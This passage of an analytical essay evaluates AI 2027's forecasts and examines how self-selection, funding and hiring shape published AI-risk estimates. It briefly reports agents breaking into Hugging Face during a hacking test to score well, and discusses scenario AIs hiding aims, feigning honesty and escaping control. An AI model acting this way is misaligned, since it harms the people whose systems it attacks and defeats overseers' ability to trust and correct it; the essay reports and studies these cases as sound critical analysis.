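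That assumption has a strong effect. If the first doubling takes five months, all the later ones together can't take more than another 45, because

5 + 5 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.9² + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50

In the model, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever it is today. Suppose a superhuman coder needs a horizon of one working month (about 167 hours). The horizon reaches that length in 27 months if it starts at one hour, and in 38 months if it starts at one minute. A starting horizon sixty times shorter therefore delays the superhuman coder by only 11 months, whereas the delay would be about 30 months if the horizon doubled every five months. titotal argued that a curve that becomes infinite at a fixed time had little support in the data and largely settled the answer in advance, and also noticed that the curve on the writers' graph did not match their model.

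The writers concede much of this, including the error in the graph. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* they write that relying on time horizons has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon a fully automated coder would need and people disagree strongly about how much the doublings will speed up. Lifland adds that he never fully trusted the old model. He set his own forecast later than the model's to allow for mistakes nobody had found yet, and he is glad he did.

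Their preferred method now starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that full automation of coding would require an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts full automation of coding in the spring of 2028.

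This model is easier to understand, but its inputs are uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4. METR thinks its own estimate is too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest believable value. If the model started from 1.04 and nothing else changed, full automation would come about two years later, in 2030.

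In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt (2025) makes a broader complaint about the steps after the superhuman coder. The writers estimated that people would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one, then cut this to about nine months by assuming that AI would make research 25 times faster. Lunt looked for the source of such figures and found mostly intuition, presented with enough statistics to look like measurement. The writers say they are highly uncertain, but Lunt is right that long appendices can make a guess seem better supported than it is. Averaging several people's guesses helps only if their errors differ, and colleagues who have discussed the question for months tend to make the same ones.

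### The chapters that nobody can grade yet

Almost all the alarming developments in *AI 2027*, including the takeoff, the AIs' hidden aims and their seizure of control, are set after the period that anyone has graded. Kokotajlo told Collier that the success of his 2021 essay should count for something, but only up to a point. That essay covered a few changes in how people use language models. *AI 2027* covers many more, including new kinds of AI system and explosive growth in their abilities, so he accepts that it is probably harder to get right even though it looks fewer years ahead.

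Accurate early chapters are weak evidence for the later ones when people with very different views of the future would have expected the same early events. Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance to a future in which AI escapes human control around 2030, and 90% to one in which AI keeps improving but people stay in charge. Coding agents that sell well and shopping agents that don't are about equally likely in both. If the events of 2025 and 2026 had a 60% chance in the first future and a 50% chance in the second, the reader should move from 10% to

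(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 12%

A reader might start by giving a scenario a 10% chance of being right. If the events seen so far had a 50% chance of happening under that scenario and only a 5% chance otherwise, the reader should raise the estimate to about 53%. The size of the increase depends on how much more likely the events were under the scenario than under its rivals.

METR's finding is the most informative of the year by this standard. Someone who expects a takeoff would be much less surprised by a large AI-driven acceleration than someone who expects progress to level off. If the finding holds up, it should raise the probability of the takeoff chapter. It does little to raise the probability of the later chapters, because AI could transform research and still remain under control.

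The hidden aims are the hardest part of the scenario to test. In the late-2025 chapter, OpenBrain's researchers can't tell whether their model is honest or has only learned to look honest where they can check. The writers would therefore expect the model to behave well at this stage whether its aims were good or bad.

Bad behaviour is easier to observe. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Mother Jones cites the attack as an example of AI systems putting a good test score ahead of their designers' wishes. This is a serious failure of control, and it is evidence against the view that AI companies would keep their systems tightly restricted. But the agents broke in for a short-term aim, to do well on a test, and investigators soon found out, whereas the AIs in the story hide a long-term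 aim from people who are looking for it.

### Scenarios as a yardstick

The writers defend detailed scenarios partly as a way to measure how fast events are moving. They write a concrete story, wait, check whether events are roughly following it, estimate the pace of events compared with the story, and shift the remaining dates accordingly. In August 2026 Kokotajlo thought events were following *AI 2027* at about 75% speed, which pointed to fully automated coding in mid-2027. At 60% speed, the date would have been early 2028.

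This works well if the rest of the story is right. If progress continues at three quarters of the predicted pace, for example, readers can use the scenario's dates to work out how late the later events will be. But someone who thinks language models will soon stop improving can accept every pace figure up to the present and still reject the dates for 2027.

The speed estimate has also been unstable. The writers put it at 65% in February and 70–90% in August, and by November they thought the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the story. Their forecasts moved almost as much. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. He and his colleagues deserve credit for publishing these changes, including the unflattering ones. But a reader who relied on the August figure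 would have had no warning of the group's November conclusion. Kokotajlo himself seems to have given the figure little weight, since he moved his August forecast by only one month in response.

Kokotajlo tells Collier that a better reason to write scenarios is that they make a writer think through things that short forecasts leave out. Sometimes a future that sounded absurd turns out to consist of plausible steps, and sometimes the writer can't fix the holes in the plot. Kokotajlo says he only thought to ask what chatbots would learn to say about their own feelings because his 2021 story had reached the point where millions of people were asking them. He encourages people to write scenarios in addition to making ordinary forecasts.

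### A sceptical forecast under the same rules

The writers also hoped that people who disagreed would publish stories of their own. Lunt, a programmer who thought *AI 2027* was far too aggressive, responded in 2025 with a list of predictions for the end of 2027. It contains few numbers, so nobody can calculate a pace for it, but one can grade it in the way the *AI 2027* writers graded their own predictions without numbers. In November 2026 some of the main items stand as follows:

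| Lunt's prediction for the end of 2027 | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI can work much longer without supervision, especially on simple, well-specified tasks | Already true |
| Nothing particularly scary happens | Hard to defend after the attack on Hugging Face |
| AI makes no important scientific breakthroughs, except by accident | Probably false |
| People broadly accept that language models are levelling off | Far off track |
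| AI is not meaningfully improving itself | In dispute |
| AI has not fully automated AI research | Holding |
| "Superintelligence" still refers to something in the future | Holding |

The last two predictions are that something won't happen by the end of 2027, so they could still fail and can't be confirmed until then. "Particularly scary" is also vague enough that Lunt could dispute whether the attack counts.

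The failed prediction about science is the most damaging, because it casts doubt on the reasoning behind the whole list. Lunt distinguished "shallow" thinking, such as recall and step-by-step logic, from the "deep" thinking that produces original ideas, and argued that language models would hardly improve at deep thinking. By November 2026 Mother Jones was describing the best models as superhuman at mathematics, and a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with the company's AI. That proof may turn out to be wrong. Even without it, the models' results in mathematics contradict Lunt's theory, unless the theory counts original proofs as shallow thinking. In that case, it no longer gives much reason to expect AI research to keep depending on humans.

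So far, *AI 2027* has described the progress of AI better than Lunt did, but Lunt is only one sceptic with a short list, and others made different predictions. The *AI 2027* team also graded its own predictions, choosing which to include, how to group them and what to drop in August. The team published its spreadsheet, but grades from an independent panel that marked both documents without knowing who wrote each claim would be more convincing.

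The two forecasts differ most over whether superintelligence will exist by the end of 2027. If it does, Lunt will have been wrong about what matters most. If it doesn't, Lunt will have been right on that point, but so will the many people who expected powerful AI a few years later. Even Lifland, when he helped write the scenario, thought the superhuman coder was about as likely to come after 2030 as before. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, that would be strong evidence against the scenario's date but only slight evidence that the rest of it will never happen.

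## How self-selection shifts the risk estimates of a field

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland chose to work on the dangers of AI, as did many of the people whose risk estimates get quoted. Self-selection occurs when people's existing beliefs affect whether they join a field, a panel or an audience. Someone who already thinks a danger is serious has more reason to work on it, so a field's risk estimates can be much higher than the public's even if none of its members has ever changed their mind.

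### From individual choices to a field's average

People start with different estimates of AI risk, often for reasons unrelated to expertise, such as temperament or a novel they read as a teenager. People with high estimates are more likely to look for jobs in the field and to accept lower pay for them. People with low estimates who join anyway are more likely to lose interest and leave. A survey of the field therefore reaches mostly people who were worried from the start.

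To illustrate how strong the effect can be with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 people have heard of a possible catastrophe and could work on preventing it.

| Estimate of the risk | People | Share who join the field | Entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 0.1% | 9 |
| 10% | 900 | 2% | 18 |
| 50% | 100 | 20% | 20 |

The 47 entrants have a median estimate of 10% and a mean of

(9 × 1% + 18 × 10% + 20 × 50%) / 47 ≈ 25%

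For all 10,000 people, the median is 1% and the mean is 2.3%. The field's mean is about eleven times higher, even though no one has changed their estimate.

The result depends on how much worry affects the decision to join. If the three joining rates were 1%, 2% and 4%, the field would have 112 members, with a median of 1% and a mean of about 4%. Departures can matter as much as arrivals. Suppose the original field of 47 keeps, after ten years, a third of the members who put the risk at 1%, two thirds of those who put it at 10% and nine tenths of those who put it at 50%. The field shrinks to 33 people, its mean rises to 31%, and its median rises from 10% to 50%.

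Self-selection doesn't show that the field is wrong. Most evolutionary biologists presumably accepted evolution before they chose the subject, and they were right. Perhaps the 100 most worried people in the example also had the best reasons. But the field's high average adds no evidence beyond the reasons its members had when they joined, so an outsider should examine those reasons rather than count how many members are worried.

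Anyone who knew the joining rates could correct for self-selection. Each entrant who puts the risk at 1% represents 1,000 people in the population, each at 10% represents 50, and each at 50% represents five. Weighting the 47 estimates by these numbers brings the mean back to 2.3%. Nobody seems to have measured the joining rates for AI safety.

The same mechanism may affect forecasts of when AI will arrive. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* compares published predictions and finds that the median person working on AGI expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. People who expect fast progress may be more likely to go into AI, and those who expect the fastest progress may choose AGI. AI Impacts acknowledges that the AGI researchers may have known more, and concludes that selection could explain a gap of roughly two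 decades at most. That limit holds only if nothing else brought the two groups' forecasts closer together.

Selection could also make AI researchers' estimates of danger too low. A student who expects AI to cure diseases has a reason to help build it, while one who expects it to kill people may choose another career. If so, selection would raise the average risk estimate among safety researchers and lower it among the engineers who build AI.

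### Worried people who leave the general pool

People who defend the high estimates sometimes reply that selection explains the generalist forecasters' low estimates as much as the safety researchers' high ones. A generalist who becomes worried about AI may leave to work on AI safety, so those who remain are the ones who were not worried.

The reply is correct in principle, but the two effects can differ greatly in size. In the invented example, the 47 entrants make up the whole new field but less than half a percent of the general population they left. Their departure lowers the mean estimate among the remaining 9,953 people only from 2.3% to 2.2%, and the median stays at 1%. AI Impacts likewise argues that most of the bias should be in the smaller, selected group.

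In a small pool, a few departures can matter more. Among 100 forecasters with the same mix of views, one gives 50%, nine give 10% and 90 give 1%. If the most worried forecaster leaves, the mean falls from 2.3% to 1.8%. That one departure has a larger effect than 47 departures had in the big population.

Superforecasters are a small pool, so the reply deserves more weight for them. But studies usually report the median, which is harder to move. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI was 0.38%, against the AI experts' 3%. Suppose a quarter of the 80 superforecasters had given 3% or more. Raising their median to 3% would then take another 40 forecasters with estimates at least that high, so a third of an original pool of 120 would have had to leave. It seems unlikely that so many left, so departures probably explain only a small part of the gap.

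Forecasters who worry about AI risk also don't always leave the pool. Malcolm Murray, interviewed in Good Judgment's *Meet Superforecaster® Malcolm Murray*, scored in the top 2% in one season of Tetlock's forecasting project and later moved full-time into assessing AI risk, but he still counts as a superforecaster. A study could classify him as a generalist or an expert, depending on its rules, and in a small sample several such decisions could change the comparison.

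Some forecasters with strong records do give high estimates. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) surveyed eleven of its members, whose combined estimate of the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 was 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first. Some had joined through social connections, which gave the group more members from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has long treated AI as a major danger. The five who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining the group gave a combined estimate of 14%.

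The five outsiders gave a lower figure even though they gave transformative AI by 2100 a slightly higher chance than the whole group did (86% against 81%). They seem to have been less convinced that such AI would escape control, as one would expect if the movement attracts or produces people who worry about that. However, Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest forecasts before combining the rest, so the outsiders' 14% relies on three people. That estimate is also still high, and the outsiders may have found reasons for concern in Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. Most of the group had at least read the report, and they had discussed it section by section over several weeks.

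### Learning as the rival explanation

People who study AI may become worried because they discover good reasons for worry. An engineer who inspects a bridge may likewise be more worried about it than the people who drive across it, and the drivers would be foolish to dismiss the engineer's warning as self-selection, because the inspection may have revealed cracks. The two explanations differ on timing: members of the field were already worried before they joined if selection is at work, but their estimates rose afterwards if they learned something.

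For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience to find out whether AI experts' knowledge of safety research explains their disagreement. Most of those he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They rated how well they knew eight technical concepts and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

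The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with safety concepts. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI more capable than people), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

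Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. His data can't show this, because worry may lead people to read the research. Imagine 100 AI researchers, of whom 20 have read about safety. Twelve of those 20 are worried, compared with eight of the other 80. Two quite different histories could have produced these numbers:

- **Selection.** Twenty researchers were worried from the start. Twelve of them read about safety, as did eight of the 80 who weren't worried, and nobody changed their mind.
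- **Learning.** Ten researchers were worried at the start. Twenty people, including two of those ten, read about safety for unrelated reasons, and the reading convinced ten more.

A survey taken today would produce the same results in both cases. The pattern could also arise if people who like abstract argument both read more about safety and find the danger more believable.

The correlation is also fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Part of the correlation may come from the few safety researchers in the sample. Most of them had taken part in the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which also supported the survey. People who join such a programme are likely to be worried already and then to learn its vocabulary, so even a small group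 of them can create a correlation between worry and familiarity with the terms.

A sceptic could use the same survey to argue that some experts are alarmed because they are unfamiliar with how current systems work. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, including standard statistical tools. But this is only a correlation, as is the link between being calm and being unfamiliar with safety research, so neither finding shows that unfamiliarity explains experts' views.

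The survey also included a small experiment that comes closer to testing for learning. Field asked respondents about their beliefs before and after each read one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. Field assigned the texts at random, so prior worry could not explain a difference between the groups. Views moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four texts had similar effects.

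This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments, since each reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people, or about 22 per reading, reached the final part of the survey. A semester of study might have a much larger effect. But the experiment doesn't support Field's suggestion that unfamiliarity causes the scepticism.

### An evening at Harvard

A public lecture in March 2026 shows both selection and persuasion more clearly. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He made his case for about 13 minutes, then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections Kestin had collected beforehand. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

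*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports anonymous surveys taken just before and after the event. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming AI companies went largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys.

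Even before the talk, the median answer was in the range of 40–60%. AI researchers had given a median of 5% to a similar question in 2023, though that question did not assume that companies would be unimpeded. Several surveys, including this one, asked in identical words whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with about 40% of the Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. The difference may partly reflect that the audience included few undergraduates and that AI had advanced in the meantime, but a free evening lecture with that title would probably also attract worried people.

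After the event, the median rose to the 60–80% range. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, so the 20-point jump in the median exaggerates the shift because the ranges are wide. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and six moved down. If the changes had been random, upward and downward moves should have been about equally common.

The talk had the most effect on people who knew the subject least:

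| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This pattern could reflect learning, because people who had already heard the arguments had less to learn from them. It is also consistent with the simpler explanation that people with settled opinions are less likely to change them. The fall among the self-described experts means little because it comes from two people.

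The estimates people gave before the talk are harder to reconcile with the idea that learning about AI makes people more worried. If it did, those who knew most should have arrived with the highest estimates, but prior familiarity had no significant correlation with the estimates. Self-selection might be hiding a link between knowledge and worry that exists in the general population. Someone who knows little about AI may attend such a lecture only if the subject frightens them, while an expert may attend out of professional interest. The novices in the room would then be more worried than most novices, and their estimates could be as high as the experts'.

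The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the change came from the arguments. People who have just spent an hour with a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. Those who disliked the talk may have left without taking the second survey. Forty people completed only the first survey, and 24 completed only the second. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later, when some of the effect could have worn off.

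The audience, especially the newcomers, also became more confident in its estimates. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and gained clarity. They may be right, but a good speech for a false claim could also make listeners more confident. It would have been useful to compare this audience with a second one that heard an equally able sceptic. If newcomers there had lowered their estimates by 12 points, the Harvard result would mostly show that people who know little about a subject tend to follow the speaker.

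### Selection among the arguments

Selection can also skew the arguments that newcomers read. People who think AI risk is nonsense will seldom spend years writing a careful refutation, while people who find it convincing may devote their careers to improving the case and answering objections. A newcomer who reads everything with an open mind will then find longer and better-prepared arguments for worry, even if the sceptics are right.

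Readers should be careful about the impression that one side has an answer to everything, because it partly depends on how many people have worked on each side. The sceptics' best argument may be one that nobody has taken the time to develop. The imbalance in numbers doesn't refute the worried side's arguments, since it would also arise if they were right.

Philosophy of religion has a similar problem, since believers have an obvious reason to choose it. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, asked academic philosophers of religion how factors such as upbringing and education had affected their work. Rasmussen (2022), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make You an Atheist?*, quotes De Cruz's counts of how many of them had changed their beliefs: 17 (12.2%) had gone from religious belief to non-belief, and 13 (9.4%) the other way. Most respondents were theists. Since these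 changes reduced the number of believers by four, they can't explain that majority, and most of the believers must have already believed when they entered the field.

The counts are informative because they record what people believed at the start as well as what they believe now. But they depend on memory, and they leave out anyone who lost their faith and then left the subject. A similar survey of AI safety researchers would be cheap, but those who now put the risk at 30% may not remember accurately what they would have said ten years earlier.

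### Measuring people before and after they enter

Economists have studied a similar question about their own students, who are often said to be unusually selfish. Simply comparing economics students with other students can't show whether economics changes people or attracts a certain type, as Girardi explains in *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* He and his colleagues studied students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and found no significant effect of economics courses on their preferences or policy views.

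Frey and Meier (2003) followed the same students over time and found that business students were more selfish than average, which they attributed to self-selection and not to teaching. Economics students did become somewhat less willing to contribute as their studies went on, but the decline was larger among medical and veterinary students. Without this comparison, the decline might have looked like an effect of studying economics. The same method can be applied to AI risk, but the results can't be carried over, because the field's literature contains direct arguments for the belief in question.

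For AI risk, researchers could ask a large group of students for their estimates before any of them had chosen a career, and ask all of them again ten years later. The later gap between the people who entered AI safety and the whole group would then divide into two parts:

later gap = (entrants' first estimate − everyone's first estimate) + (entrants' change − everyone's change)

The first part measures selection, and the second measures how much more the entrants' average rose than that of the whole group, which might have become more worried because of the news. Suppose everyone's average goes from 2.3% to 4% and the entrants' average ends up at 25%, a gap of 21 points. Selection accounts for about 18 of those points if the entrants began at 20%, but only about three if they began at 5%.

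The researchers would have to track people who enter the field and then leave. If they surveyed only those still in it, the average risk estimate could rise because less worried members had left, as in the invented example, where it rose from 25% to 31%.

Even a clear rise in people's risk estimates after they join the field could have causes other than good arguments, because new members also acquire colleagues, friends and employers who share a view. A training fellowship with more qualified applicants than places could help separate these causes by selecting fellows from those applicants by lottery. Winners and losers would be equally worried on average when they applied, so a later difference between them would come from the fellowship and what followed from it. The organisers could also give some of the losers, again chosen at random, the same material to read at home. If these losers'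 estimates rose as much as the winners' did, the arguments would probably be responsible, but if only the winners' estimates rose, their new social and professional ties would be a more likely cause.

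## How funders, employers and authors affect which estimates appear

Even if everyone in a field gives an honest estimate, money can affect which estimates the public sees. A city that pays for ten studies of floods and none of fires will have detailed figures about floods but not fires. Funders and employers can influence which questions researchers study, whom organisations hire, which results spread, and what people feel free to say. Each of these can raise or lower the published estimates of AI risk.

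### Who pays for the main estimates

Many of the best-known estimates about AI risk come from three small organisations. AI Impacts surveys AI researchers, the Forecasting Research Institute runs tournaments and panels, and the AI Futures Project writes scenarios. All three take money from donors who consider AI a serious danger.

Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, supports two of them. Its pages *AI Impacts — General Support*, *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*, *Forecasting Research Institute Science of Forecasting* and *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* list these grants:

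| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | General support (three grants) | $1,034,893 |
| AI Impacts | Survey of experts | $345,000 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Science of forecasting, over three years | $6,305,675 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | General support, over three years from 2025 | $10,080,000 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Panel of AI experts, over two years | $1,071,000 |
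| Forecasting Research Institute | Three smaller awards | $285,000 |

These total about $19.1 million. The foundation Good Ventures also lists the $10.08 million award in *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*, but this is the same money.

The AI Futures Project says its main funders are the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor. In September 2025 it reported $1.44 million from the fund and $3.05 million from private donors. The fund helps donors choose organisations that work to improve humanity's long-term chances of survival. AI Impacts names both the fund and Open Philanthropy as supporters, and says its new work takes place at MIRI, Nate Soares's organisation.

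A large funder's opinion can also influence other donors. Forethought, a research group, told potential supporters that Coefficient Giving had endorsed it and was recommending it to other donors. If many donors follow the same adviser, a group may have several donors whose support all depends on that adviser's judgment.

A shared funder does not show that a result is biased. Organisations with Open Philanthropy's support have published very different numbers, including the superforecasters' median estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. That figure was awkward for anyone who wanted to raise the alarm, but Open Philanthropy still gave the institute a $75,000 prize for its write-up of the tournament, and later the $10.08 million grant. This is good evidence that the funder does not pay only for high estimates. It is weaker evidence against subtler influence, such as choosing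 which questions are studied, which a funder can do even if it accepts any answer.

### Which questions get studied

If funders influence the choice of questions, donors who worry about catastrophe should fund more estimates of catastrophe than of other outcomes. The grants fit this prediction fairly well. Open Philanthropy lists its support for AI Impacts under "potential risks from advanced AI", and part of its largest grant to the Forecasting Research Institute is for estimating existential risks. But the institute's panel of AI experts also forecasts AI's capabilities, adoption and economic effects.

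AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, half of whom put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 5% or more. Some researchers think the funders' interests also affected the survey's framing. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he declined to take part because many of the questions came from an "existential-risk perspective". Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replies that at least one survey should cover whether AI researchers worry about extinction. She adds that she has written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting it.

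Grace is right that the question is worth asking, and a respondent could answer 0%. Still, putting a number on a danger can make it seem better established than one that nobody has tried to estimate. Dietterich would prefer research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit. Such research would cost more than a survey but be more useful, because respondents to the survey don't have to support their predictions.

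AI companies can influence the choice of questions in the opposite direction. They hold most of the information about their unreleased systems, so outsiders often can't study a danger unless a company gives them access. If a company never asks how likely its next system is to escape control, it will publish no estimate of that risk, and a customer or a politician may take the lack of an estimate as a sign that there is little to worry about.

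### Who gets hired

Organisations that hire people with similar views tend to produce similar estimates, even if nobody tells the staff what to conclude. In a small field, people may also move between organisations. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, worked at AI Impacts, then the Center on Long-Term Risk, then OpenAI, according to the AI Futures Project, which he now leads. When two of these organisations agree, readers can't treat their estimates as fully independent.

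One career doesn't show how common such overlap is. Grace told Scientific American that she doesn't know what all her colleagues believe about existential risk, and that their beliefs vary more than people think. Nobody seems to have compared the estimates of people who got jobs at these organisations with those of equally qualified applicants who didn't.

Hiring can also lower the risk estimates that come from AI companies. Worried people may avoid these companies, and those who join may become less worried as their salaries, friendships and reputations come to depend on the work. Both effects would make a company's staff less worried than equally knowledgeable people elsewhere. The best measurements of this kind of difference come from toxicology.

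### What toxicologists' employers reveal

Many toxicologists work for companies that make or sell chemicals, while others work for universities or governments. Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked toxicologists in three countries whether they agreed that if a study shows that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure that it will cause cancer in humans. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, in *Intuitive Toxicology*, describe the original American survey. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, in *Intuitive Toxicology II*, repeated it in Canada, and Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996), in *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, did so in Britain. The shares who agreed were:

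| Country | Respondents | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 170 | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canada | 150 of 490 members | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Britain | 312 of 857 members | 30% | 39% | 35% |

The gap between industry and university scientists was 27 percentage points in the United States, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. The British gap could easily be due to chance, because with about 116 people from industry and 82 from universities, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six. But chance is a poor explanation for the whole pattern, because industry scientists were the least convinced in all three countries.

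The industry scientists trusted animal tests less than academics did only when the tests had found cancer. In Canada, about 70% of both groups agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. When the question specified that the animals had developed cancer, agreement fell by 26 points among industry scientists and by 13 among academics. In Britain, industry scientists trusted animal tests more than academics did in general (52% against 37%), but less when the tests had found cancer. This fits the idea that people examine evidence more critically when it threatens their employer.

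The British gap may have more innocent explanations. Most of the British toxicologists thought that animal studies overstate the danger to humans, partly because very high doses can cause cancer in ways that ordinary exposure does not. Industry scientists had more experience testing products and may have been more aware of this problem. They were also more often men, and in Britain men were less likely than women to accept that a cancer in animals predicts one in humans. But the share of women differed by only 15 points, so even a 20-point disagreement between the sexes would explain just three points of the gap.

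Slovic and colleagues conclude that the effect of affiliation is real but that its causes need more research. The gap could come from self-selection. The surveys also don't show which group was right, and if the industry scientists understood the tests better, their view was more accurate than the academics'.

Fierce Pharma's *Toxicologists critique chemical risk assessments* describes a survey of 937 members of the American Society of Toxicology, in which 96% said that Greenpeace overstates the health risks of chemicals and 57% said that the American Chemistry Council, an industry association, understates them. Many toxicologists work in industry and may judge it kindly, so the difference doesn't show that campaigners are less accurate than companies.

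These surveys have limited relevance to AI. Toxicologists have animal tests and medical records as evidence, yet their employers still seem to influence their judgments. No outcomes can correct judgments about human extinction, so employers have more room to influence them. But we can't apply the size of the effect to AI risk estimates, because those are probabilities, while the surveys measured how many people agreed with a statement.

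### Which results get published and repeated

Publicity can shift the estimates people hear without changing any individual estimate. Suppose ten research groups estimate the chance that a dam will fail. Five say 1%, three say 5% and two say 20%, so the mean is 6%. If newspapers give each 5% estimate twice as much coverage as a 1% estimate, and each 20% estimate five times as much, the average estimate a reader encounters is about 11%. If the dam's owner instead stops the two most worried groups from publishing, the mean of the published estimates falls to 2.5%.

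The coverage of AI Impacts' survey shows some of this selection. The survey covered many aspects of AI's future, but Scientific American reports that the headlines were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Journalists, who stood to gain readers from an alarming number, made that choice, and there is no sign that the funders did.

Scenario writers also benefit from attention. When the AI Futures Project asked for donations, it cited about a million visitors to the *AI 2027* website, an article in the New York Times, two podcasts, and talks at influential organisations. A dramatic story is more likely than a dull one to get such coverage, so a group that needs donations has a reason to write a dramatic one. This doesn't mean that the team shaded its forecasts, but people who wrote equally careful stories in which little happens may have had trouble finding readers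 or paid work.

The spread of ideas also depends on who reads and reviews them. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that several overlapping groups, including effective altruists and people who study existential risk, have merged into one community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities, which support one another: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might find the subject through a book club, be persuaded by what they read on the forums, choose a career on the community's advice, and then read and post research on the same forums.

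If Ahmed and colleagues are right, an argument can become familiar and respected without ever facing a hostile reviewer. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* raises a similar worry, that researchers who built their own institutions outside universities may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its faults. However, Ahmed and colleagues examined only one community in depth, so their study can't show that AI safety is unusually closed. Economists also have career advisers, shared assumptions and prizes. The study also doesn't measure how much these practices change anyone's risk estimate.

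AI companies have more direct control over what appears, because they decide which internal results to release. Anthropic may have had good commercial or security reasons for its redactions in METR's November report. But a company could withhold evidence of danger in the same way, and readers would often not know that the evidence existed.

### What people feel free to say

Safety researchers who depend on donors worried about AI may keep quiet about their doubts, and employees of AI companies may not voice their fears. If so, the researchers' private estimates of the risk should be lower than their public ones, and the employees' should be higher.

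There is little direct evidence about safety researchers. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts, asking them not to defer to other people's opinions and inviting them to name mistakes their community had made. They disagreed with the community's standard views more than the interviewer had expected. This suggests that the field is less uniform than it looks from outside, and that its members will criticise it when asked. The interviews don't show whether a junior researcher would put the same criticism in a grant application.

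The pressure on company staff is easier to document because some of it has been in writing. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. OpenAI dropped the condition after it became public. Nobody knows how many former employees had signed and stayed silent, or how many of them had serious concerns.

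Some critics believe the pressure extends well beyond company staff. In an editorial quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the editors of the journal issue that included Ahmed's paper wrote that a few wealthy industrialists seem to limit what mainstream computer science journals can publish. This is an accusation rather than a measured effect, and it applies to both sides of the debate over AI risk, since the industrialists who pay for AI research include some who warn about extinction.

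Researchers could measure the effect by asking a random half of a group for signed estimates and the other half for anonymous ones. If safety researchers gave lower estimates when anonymous, and company engineers gave higher ones, both groups would have been adjusting their public views to suit the people who pay them.

### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

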